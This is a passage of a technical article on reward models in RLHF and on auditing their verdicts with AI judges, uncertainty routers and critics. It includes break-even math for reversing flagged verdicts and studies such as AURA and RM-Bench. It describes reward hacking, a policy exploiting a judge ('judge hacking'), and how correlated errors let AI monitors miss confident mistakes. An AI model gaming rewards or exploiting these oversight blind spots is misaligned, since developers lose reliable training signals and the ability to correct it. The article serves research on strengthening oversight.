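# Using AI critics to audit reward-model judgments, and where AI oversight of training signals fails

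## What does a reward model judge, and why have another AI check it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how good the answer is. Developers use that score as the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores bad answers highly, the language model can learn to produce them. In an AI audit, a second model, the auditor, checks whether some of the reward model's verdicts (a score, an accept or reject, or a choice between two answers) are correct. An auditor that writes specific objections to an answer is called a critic. A judge is a general language model prompted to give verdicts, and it can also serve as an auditor.

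### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from these preferences. In the usual procedure, as described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), labelers see a prompt with two answers and pick one. Each pick is recorded as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The developer then takes a copy of a language model, gives it a final layer that outputs a single number, and trains it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

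The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

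Say the scores are 2.1 and 1.3. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people would pick the first answer about 69% of the time. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which here is 0.37 if the labeler picked the first answer and 1.17 if they picked the second.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score for this prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that two reward models can give quite different scores and still be equivalent, which makes it harder to measure how sure a reward model is. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is true. If labelers lean towards longer answers, a reward model that rewards length will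 fit their picks better than one that doesn't.

With the reward model fixed, the developer trains the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The subtracted term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes sense because the reward model learned from a limited sample of answers, and its scores deserve less trust on text unlike that sample.

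The optimizer still needs a standard against which to call a reward high or low. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. (Reinforcement learning texts call that network a critic too, but it has nothing to do with critics that write objections.) Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the extra network and compares several answers to the same prompt. In the form that Yang, Fu and colleagues give in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is

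$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers get rewards of 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5, their advantages are about 1.52, 0.17, −0.51 and −1.18, and training pushes the first two up and the other two down. If the reward model wrongly gives the last answer 2.5 instead, the advantages become about 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and 1.26. That one error changes the update for every answer in the group. The worst answer now gets the strongest push upward, and training pushes the second answer down even though its own score was fine.

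### How a small error grows under optimization

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the developer wanted the reward to measure. It can happen even when the reward model is almost always right. Suppose one answer in a thousand gets an undeserved top score and all other scores are correct. Checking one random answer would reveal the error 0.1% of the time. But developers also use reward models for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. This selection favors overrated answers, so they are chosen more often as $n$ grows, even though the reward model's accuracy stays the same. An overrated answer is selected in about 1.6% of cases with $n = 16$ and in 63% with $n = 1{,}000$.

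The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at the scale they needed cost too much, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels, and the experimenters then optimized against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted

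$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate constants for each method (this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight above). For best-of-$n$ the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. They chose that formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it held.

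Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the true score plus independent noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance, but under fairly mild assumptions the true score would keep rising. Either the noise breaks those assumptions or the proxy has other faults. Larger proxies and more comparison data both helped. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and gave no better gold score at a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The pattern is not limited to these GPT-3-era models, or even to separate reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by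 GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Some wrong verdicts do no damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a preprint by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), analyzes which ones matter in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and a linear policy. A wrong score that is still below the policy's average reward is usually harmless, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help if the policy writes that answer often and would otherwise get stuck on it. The harmful errors are high scores for bad answers, and middling scores for bad answers that the policy already produces more often than the best ones.

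Their result on rare answers looks reassuring because a wrong score on an answer that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. This seems to conflict with the best-of-$n$ arithmetic, but best-of-$n$ with a large $n$ finds rare answers by drawing many samples, while a gradient step weights each answer by its probability. However, the probability that the proof counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee weakens in a long run.

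### How to count a reward model's mistakes

Benchmarks measure verdict accuracy on trios of the kind used in training. The reward model scores the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ separately, and it gets a point if the chosen one scores higher:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

Testing a reward model requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and these are hard to find. Held-out human preferences make a poor test because annotators disagree, which Lambert and colleagues say caps accuracy on the older datasets at 60 to 70%. RewardBench therefore uses 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as working code paired with code that has a bug. Its sections cover chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning. The best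 open model at the time scored 89.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many benchmark pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, so a reward model can pass by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this in most of its test by using GPT-4o to write both answers. In one example, a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. The accuracy formula counts the first comparison as a full success, although under Bradley-Terry a gap of 0.01 gives the correct answer only about a 50% chance of being preferred.

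To separate style from substance, they wrote each answer in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compared every correct version with every wrong one, giving nine pairings for each of 1,327 prompts. "Hard" accuracy covers the pairings in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The reward model with the best overall average preferred the correct answer in only 46.6% of these pairings, which is worse than guessing, and in only 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairings.

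Those are 2024 figures, and reward models have improved a lot since. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a table in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open model, reaches 70.1% on the hard pairs. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists another model in the same series, based on Llama 3.1 8B, at 92.8% on RM-Bench as a whole, compared with a best average of about 70% in 2024.

It is less clear whether reward models with high benchmark scores train better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%, and tested what its scores predict. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a 0.87 correlation with best-of-16 performance. They predicted the results of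 PPO training less well. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers often failed to help because they had started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the policy had. Shang and colleagues trained four small open models (1 to 3 billion parameters) against 13 reward models each and found correlations below 0.4 between pairwise accuracy and the gain from training, using another reward model as the ground truth. An audit that raises a benchmark score may therefore not improve the trained policy, so a claim that it helps training requires measuring the policy as well.

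### Why use an AI as the auditor?

People could check a reward model's judgments, but the volume makes this difficult. One modest training run by Xu and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts with four answers each, which makes about 120,000 pairs to compare. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) call human annotation slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale, and Yang and colleagues add that it costs more as reasoning traces grow longer. People also miss errors, and when a task approaches the limit of an expert's ability, the expert may need a model's help to find them at all. Yang and colleagues cite Saunders and others (2022) on this point. OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, to give human reviewers this kind of help.

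A second AI may do better than the first because it can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a standard reward model produces its score in a single pass. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this made a large difference in some areas. Their own reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 44.9% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 78.9%. In mathematics the scores were 59.5% and 95.7%, but in safety they were 91.2% and 92.0%, so the judge added almost nothing there. The judge's mathematics score may be somewhat inflated, since RM-Bench takes those problems from a public dataset that could have been in a recent model's training data.

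The judge took 1,113 seconds to evaluate all of RewardBench and the reward model took 107, which is why developers don't simply replace reward models with judges. Li and colleagues note that a judge's verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, and that a judge may score answer A 5 and answer B 4 yet fail to pick A in a direct comparison. A judge's reliability also depends on the information it receives. A reference-based judge gets a correct solution along with the answer, while a reference-free judge gets only the question and the answer, and is less reliable when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

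### Labels, rewards and checks

Work on AI feedback puts language models into three different jobs, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

An AI can supply the labels by picking the better answer in each pair, as a human labeler would. An ordinary reward model then learns from these picks. Anthropic's Constitutional AI does this for harmlessness. The AI labels the pairs before the policy starts to train, so its errors affect the policy only to the extent that the reward model has learned them.

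An AI judge can supply the reward by scoring the policy's answers during training. Because the optimizer acts directly on those scores, the problems of search and overoptimization apply to the judge. A policy that learns to write wrong answers the judge accepts is judge hacking.

An AI can also check another model's reward, which is auditing in the proper sense. The reward model makes a judgment, the auditor examines it, and the developer decides what to do when they differ. An auditor can let a bad judgment through or, as is easy to forget, overturn a good one. If a reward model is right 95% of the time and the auditor 90%, letting the auditor decide every case makes the reward less accurate.

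In practice, the same AI can both check the reward model and supply the reward. Xu and colleagues send an AI judge only the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, and the judge's verdict then replaces the reward model's in the policy update. The policy can therefore learn to exploit the judge on those pairs.

### What a test of the audit needs

Agreement between an auditor and a reward model does little to show that either is right. Suppose each judges the same 1,000 pairs and gets 900 right. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 820 pairs and are both wrong on 10. If their errors fall on the same pairs, they agree on all 1,000 and are both wrong on 100, so the auditor catches none of the reward model's errors. Telling these cases apart requires a source of truth that depends on neither model. Yang and colleagues warn that as feedback relies less on independent evidence,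 it becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models share more often than chance would produce.

Benchmarks differ in how well they meet this need. RM-Bench checks code with unit tests and mathematics against known answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors planted in its chat answers. In RewardBench 2, small programs check whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, but the factuality labels come from two language models that had to agree, with spot checks by the researchers. A language model auditor's score on the factuality part therefore partly measures its agreement with other language models. Gao and colleagues use a gold reward model in place of human labelers, which makes overoptimization easy to measure but can't reveal where the gold model's mistakes would differ from those of human labelers.

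During training, the equivalent safeguard is a hidden anchor, a held-out check against correct answers that neither the judge nor the policy ever receives. Mathematics and code provide plenty of correct answers for such a check. Creative writing and open-ended advice have no answer key. The closest substitute is human judgment, but people disagreed often enough on the older preference datasets to limit accuracy to 60 or 70%.

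## How does an auditing model check a verdict, and which verdicts does it see?

Whether an audit makes a reward model's verdicts more accurate depends on how often the auditor is right when it disagrees with them, and on which verdicts it sees.

### One audit, step by step

To check a reward model's choices between pairs of answers in a training batch, a developer first has to draw a sample. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the reward model is wrong. A sample of suspicious-looking pairs turns up more errors per check, but its error rate will be higher than the whole batch's. A developer who wants both an unbiased estimate and more errors per check therefore needs two samples.

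The auditor then judges each sampled pair for itself. In the setup of Xu and colleagues, the judge's prompt contains the conversation, the two answers and six criteria such as correctness and safety. The judge labels the first answer as better, the second as better, or the comparison as uncertain. The prompt leaves out the reward model's choice so that the judge can't go along with it. Judges can also favor an answer because of its position, so *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) shows the two answers in random order.

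If the auditor picks the other answer, the developer can record a flag and leave the verdict alone, which is enough for measuring the reward model. The developer can also relabel or drop the pair before training the next reward model. During reinforcement learning, the auditor's verdict can override the reward model's in the current update. The most expensive option is to have a person review the pair and decide.

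### When reversing flagged verdicts makes things worse

If 200 of 1,000 pairwise verdicts are wrong, an auditor that flags 70% of the wrong verdicts and 15% of the right ones would catch 140 errors but also flag 120 of the 800 right verdicts. Reversing every flagged verdict would fix 140 and break 120, leaving 180 errors instead of 200.

Now suppose the auditor shares some of the reward model's blind spots (for example, both overrate the same polished style) and catches only 40% of the errors. The number of false alarms doesn't change.

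| | Auditor catches 70% of errors | Auditor catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 140 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 120 |
| False alarms | 120 | 120 |
| Errors after reversing every flagged verdict | 180 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 |
| Errors after dropping every flagged verdict | 60 of 740 (8.1%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

With 240 errors after reversal, the developer would have done better to skip the audit.

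The break-even point is easy to derive. Let $e$ be the reward model's error rate, $d$ the detection rate (the share of wrong verdicts that the auditor flags) and $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of right verdicts that it flags). After reversal, the errors are the ones the auditor missed plus the ones it created:

$$e' = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

Reversal helps when $e' < e$, which simplifies to

$$f < d \cdot \frac{e}{1-e}$$

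With $e = 0.2$ the fraction is 0.25. An auditor with $d = 0.7$ can then have a false-alarm rate of up to 17.5%, so 15% narrowly passes. With $d = 0.4$ the limit drops to 10%. The limit also tightens as the reward model improves. At $e = 0.05$ and $d = 0.7$, the false-alarm rate must stay below 3.7%, so an auditor that helped a weak reward model can damage a better one. The condition is equivalent to requiring that more than half of the flags be right. In the example, 140 of 260 are, or 54%.

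If every disagreement on a pairwise verdict counts as a flag, reversing all the flagged verdicts is the same as replacing the reward model's verdicts with the auditor's. The 180 remaining errors are therefore the auditor's own. To do better than this replacement, an audit has to ignore some disagreements or review only the pairs on which the auditor is more accurate than the reward model.

Dropping flagged pairs tolerates many more auditor mistakes than reversing their verdicts does. It lowers the error rate whenever $d > f$, meaning that the auditor flags a larger share of wrong verdicts than of right ones. In the table, it helps even where reversal does harm. But it also discards data, including the 120 right verdicts that were flagged.

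Yeh and Li's experiments mostly support this. They compared 13 ways of cleaning preference datasets by training Llama 3 8B on the cleaned pairs and scoring its answers with a gold reward model. They audited dataset labels, some from people and some from language models, but the choice between dropping and reversing is the same. With GPT-4o as the auditor, reversing flagged labels gave a lower average score than no cleaning on all four datasets, while dropping them gave a higher score on three. The gap was widest when a majority vote of six public reward models flagged the labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average score was 8.48 after dropping the flagged pairs, 3.18 after reversing them, and 6.32 with no cleaning. Head-to-head comparisons of the trained models gave more mixed results. With GPT-4o as the auditor, reversing did better than dropping on two datasets, but GPT-4o also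 judged those comparisons, so they are a weak check on its own labels.

Reversing disputed labels sometimes improves the trained policy. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human preference labels and reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of one dataset (HH-RLHF) and 20% of another (TL;DR). On HH-RLHF, the trained policies beat a common starting model 55.7% of the time with the reversals and 51.0% without them. On TL;DR, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. Yeh and Li tried a similar method on HH-RLHF, and the average score fell from 6.00 to 5.25. The two experiments trained and scored policies differently, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

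Applying the condition requires an estimate of $f$, and a bad answer key can inflate that estimate. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judges on answers that should follow from a set of source passages. The test introduces a specific false claim and records whether each answer repeats it. Judges often flagged answers that had avoided the claim. People examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none were real. Most of the answers contained some other error, or the test's label was wrong. The true rate of false alarms among such cases could still be as high as about 12%, because the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at $3/n$ when $n$ checks find none.

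The strength of a flag matters too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find bad benchmark labels, based on which items each of 114 models gets right. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The share rose to 95% among the 200 strongest flags. Acting only on strong flags therefore makes the condition easier to meet. But a subjective item has no correct label, so reversing its label achieves nothing and dropping the item makes more sense.

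### Which verdicts are worth sending

The break-even condition applies separately to each group of verdicts, and error rates can differ widely between groups. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, Xu and colleagues' own reward model is wrong 55.1% of the time. There $e/(1-e)$ is 1.23, so any auditor that flags wrong verdicts at least as often as right ones will help. On the safety pairs, the same reward model is wrong 8.8% of the time, so an auditor that catches 70% of the errors helps only if it flags fewer than 6.8% of the correct verdicts. A developer would therefore like to send the auditor only the hard pairs. But nobody has labeled the pairs as hard or easy during training, so the developer needs some signal from the reward model that a verdict is unreliable.

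The simplest signal is a narrow margin. *CAMEL* (2026) uses a language model that answers "A" or "B" and measures its confidence as

$$c(x) = \left| \log \frac{P(\text{A} \mid x)}{P(\text{B} \mid x)} \right|$$

A split of 90% to 10% gives a confidence of 2.2, and 55% to 45% gives 0.2. Most of the model's errors on its training pairs occurred when its confidence was low, so CAMEL has it judge low-confidence pairs a second time, at greater length. Because the same model makes both judgments, this is closer to proofreading than to an independent audit.

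A narrow margin can mean two things, though. The answers may be so close that people would disagree about which is better (aleatoric uncertainty), or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, so the reward model has little basis for judging it (epistemic uncertainty). A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar pairs, but not with answers that are equally good.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty is harder. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the reward model outputs an upper and a lower bound with each score. Good bounds should match how often the model is right. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested existing methods on three preference datasets and found that they were generally better than random selection at finding reliable scores, but results varied by dataset.

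### A router based on uncertainty

Xu and colleagues built a router that decides for each pair whether to trust the reward model or ask a stronger judge. The argument for the router is that DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, while a leading open reward model at the time scored 46.6%.

The reward model is pairwise, meaning it reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs one number, the estimated difference in reward between them. Unlike an ordinary reward model's scores, this difference can't shift by an arbitrary constant, so uncertainty about it is well defined.

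The model is Llama 3.1 8B trained on 6,766 preference pairs, each shown in both orders. Its last layer is a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch distances, so that distance inside the network still says something about how different two inputs are. The Gaussian process layer then measures how far a new pair lies from the training pairs. If $h$ is the network's internal representation of the pair and $\phi(h)$ a fixed random transformation of it into 4,096 features, the layer computes

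$$g = \phi(h)^\top \beta, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi(h)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(h)}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}$$

Here $g$ is the raw estimate of the reward difference, with learned weights $\beta$, and $u$ is the uncertainty. The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from one extra pass over the training data, with

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i \sigma(p_i)\big(1-\sigma(p_i)\big)\,\phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

Each training pair adds to $\Sigma^{-1}$ and so shrinks $\Sigma$ in that pair's direction. The value of $u$ is close to its minimum of 1 for a new pair that resembles many training pairs, and larger for an unfamiliar one. A larger $u$ pulls the estimated difference $p$ towards zero. The extra components lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

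The router compares $u$ with a threshold $\bar{u}$:

$$\tilde{p}(x,y_i,y_j) = \begin{cases} p(x,y_i,y_j) & \text{if } u \le \bar{u} \\ J(x,y_i,y_j) & \text{if } u > \bar{u} \end{cases}$$

$J$ expresses DeepSeek-R1's verdict as a reward difference of 2 if it favors $y_i$, −2 if it favors $y_j$ and 0 for a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2 gives the favored response an 88% chance of being preferred, so the verdict is treated as strong but not conclusive evidence.

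Policy training needs an advantage for every answer, and differences are enough to compute it. In the variant of reinforcement learning that they use (RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out"), each answer's reward is compared with the average of the other answers to the same prompt. With $K$ answers this is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \tilde{p}(x,y_i,y_j)$$

Suppose the reward model's differences between four answers match scores of 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The advantages are then 1.20, 0.13, −0.40 and −0.93. If the comparison between the top two answers is uncertain and the judge prefers the second, the difference between them changes from 0.8 to −2. The first answer's advantage falls to 0.27 and the second's rises to 1.07. The other two advantages stay the same because none of their comparisons changed.

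To find out whether uncertainty picks the right pairs, Xu and colleagues compared the router with one that sends the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Test | No judge | About 10% sent, uncertain | About 10% sent, random | About 43% sent, uncertain | About 43% sent, random | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
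| RM-Bench | 68.0 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 44.9 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 65.3 | 59.1 | 78.9 |

Counting calls slightly overstates the router's efficiency, because uncertain pairs are harder and the judge takes longer over them. The router was still faster on RewardBench, reaching 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. The RM-Bench gains came mainly from mathematics and code, which make up 757 of the 1,327 prompts by the count in *Patterning in Practice*. The labels for those prompts come from answer keys and unit tests, so agreement with another language model can't explain the improvement.

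Routing can also be more accurate than using the judge alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the reward model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, but the combination scored 98.3% with 42.5% of all pairs sent to the judge. The two models must have made different mistakes, and the router left the reward model many of the pairs it had right.

The evidence that routing improves the trained policy is much weaker than the evidence that it improves the verdicts. Xu and colleagues trained policies, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, with each kind of routing. On Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with an older GPT-4's, the starting model won 24.5% of the time. Training with the reward model alone raised this to 28.1%. Sending the 18.3% most uncertain pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, and sending a similar number at random raised it to 28.5%. The confidence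 intervals are about two points either way, so they overlap for all three trained policies. A second test, AlpacaEval 2.0, put the policies in the same order when it corrected for answer length, with 25.4% for the reward model alone, 26.5% for uncertainty routing and 26.0% for random routing. When 6.4% of pairs were routed at random, the Arena-Hard result was 26.5%, lower than with no judge, which may be noise. Language models scored both tests, so these results are at best suggestive evidence that routing improves the policy.

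### Confident errors never reach the judge

If the reward model is wrong about a familiar kind of pair, the router doesn't send the pair to the judge, and training uses the wrong reward.

On the benchmark, the combined system sent 44.1% of pairs to the judge and reached 65.3% accuracy on the hard pairs, 13.6 points below the judge's accuracy when it decided all of the hard pairs. The system uses the judge's verdict on every pair it sends, so the shortfall must come from the pairs left to the reward model, where the reward model made more errors than the judge would have.

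This is because $u$ measures distance from the training pairs, and its formula doesn't directly include the labels on those pairs. As a result, $u$ usually can't distinguish an error that the reward model learned from plenty of data from something it learned correctly. For example, if the reward model has learned from its labelers to favor length, every new comparison of a long answer with a short one will resemble the training pairs, and $u$ will stay low.

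*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests a different kind of uncertainty estimate by reversing a growing share of the training labels. The reward model became more confident as it learned the reversed preference. That is correct behavior for a model of its data, but it doesn't help a developer find bad labels. Two ensemble methods in the same tests gave much the same uncertainty in every domain, so they couldn't identify the unfamiliar ones.

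Reward models can also be most overconfident on the judgments that most need checking. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Before recalibration, these models consistently overestimated that likelihood, especially on harder problems and when a weaker model had written the solution. Recalibration removed most of the average bias. This makes a confidence threshold more meaningful, but individual errors can still have confidence above it.

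Sending the confident verdicts to a judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, as a first stage before slower language model judges, on 5,003 items with human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, 86.5% did, compared with an expected 48%. Passing the uncertain verdicts to the judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Xu and colleagues had more to gain because their judge was far more accurate than their reward model.

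A developer can still look for confident errors by checking a random sample of the verdicts that the router would keep. If all 300 verdicts in a sample are right, the rule of three puts the error rate in that group below about 1%. This works only if the check doesn't miss the same errors as the reward model, so some of the 300 need to be checked against an answer key or by a person.

### Trust, correct or verify

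*AURA*, a preprint by Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), audits a language model judge that has picked the better answer in each pair. For every pair, it estimates $q$, the probability that a person would agree with the judge. It keeps the verdict if $q$ is at least 0.5 and reverses it otherwise. In each round, people judge a few pairs, and their judgments improve the estimates for the rest.

AURA uses a frozen reward model to help audit the judge's verdicts, so here the reward model is part of the audit rather than its target. AURA takes the reward model's internal representation of the answer the judge preferred and subtracts its representation of the other answer. A small network turns the difference into a first estimate of $q$. AURA then adjusts this estimate using similar pairs and the verdicts that people have already confirmed or rejected.

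Pairs with middling estimates go through one more step:

$$q^{+} = \tilde{q} + \eta_{+} m^{+}(1-\tilde{q}), \qquad q_{\text{new}} = q^{+} - \eta_{-} m^{-} q^{+}$$

The term $m^{+}$ measures how strongly a pair resembles trusted verdicts, and $m^{-}$ measures how strongly it resembles verdicts that people rejected. The factors $\eta_{+}$ and $\eta_{-}$ scale the resulting upward and downward adjustments. If a pair starts at 0.55, with $\eta_{+}m^{+} = 0.1$ and $\eta_{-}m^{-} = 0.2$, it rises to 0.595 and then drops to 0.476, so AURA would now reverse the verdict.

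AURA computes a query score to choose which pairs people check. The score depends mainly on uncertainty, $1 - |2q - 1|$, which is 0.95 for the pair above and only 0.2 for a pair with $q = 0.9$. It also favors pairs the network should learn more from, pairs unlike any that people have checked, and pairs strongly influenced by trusted verdicts. People check the pairs with the highest scores. Their answers fix $q$ at 1 or 0, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle.

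Zhang and colleagues tested this on human votes from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two sets of chatbot comparisons. With GPT-5.4 as the judge on 2,949 coding pairs, agreement with people rose from 63.92% to 67.20%, using about 101 human checks. Across all question types, the gains for GPT-5.4, its smaller version and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Weaker judges gained far more. Qwen2.5 7B started at 53.73% on coding, barely better than guessing, and reached 77.74% with about 279 checks, although the result varied by almost 10 points between runs. Simpler classifiers given the same features and 590 human labels for the GPT-5.4 pairs all made the verdicts slightly or clearly worse.

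The GPT-5.4 gain, 3.28% of 2,949 pairs, is about 97 verdicts, slightly fewer than the roughly 101 that people checked. Human checks can't explain the Qwen result, a net gain of more than 2,100 verdicts, so AURA's own reversals must account for most of it. For strong judges, it is less clear how much AURA adds beyond finding good pairs for people to check.

In a test on 2,820 coding pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA reversed 164 verdicts and gained 3.33 points, or 94 verdicts net, which means about 129 reversals were right and 35 were wrong. It detected only 12.5% of the judge's errors, but its false-alarm rate was just 2%, well under the break-even limit of about 7%. People also checked about 97 pairs in the main experiment with this judge, and the totals don't show how much of the gain came from those checks. If nearly all of them exposed an error, AURA's other reversals were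 right about as often as they were wrong. If they found errors only at the judge's average rate of 36%, AURA produced most of the gain.

When Zhang and colleagues switched off the step that spreads evidence from trusted and rejected verdicts in the same test, AURA reversed 2,250 of the 2,820 verdicts and accuracy fell from 63.55% to 53.40%. These figures imply that it reversed about 96% of the judge's wrong verdicts but also about 71% of the correct ones. To avoid lowering accuracy, it could have reversed at most about 55% of the correct ones.

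AURA assumes that verdicts on similar pairs deserve similar trust. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges under certain conditions, but it can still converge to a wrong estimate. In their simulations, it usually raised accuracy from 73.75% to about 85%. But accuracy fell below its starting level when trustworthy and untrustworthy verdicts overlapped heavily and the data had many dimensions, because a pair's neighbors then provided little information about it.

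## Which errors do AI critics find, and which do they invent?

A critic can go wrong in more ways than a judge that only picks an answer. It can miss a real error, complain about something trivial (a nitpick) or describe an error that isn't there (an invented bug). It can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Two OpenAI projects, from 2022 and 2024, measured these mistakes in detail. Their models are old and their error rates are a poor guide to current critics, but the trade-off they found between catching errors and inventing them is still worth understanding.

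### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned language models to imitate critiques written by people. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

Labelers then read summaries of longer passages and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. For summaries written by the model, the critiques raised the share in which labelers found any flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

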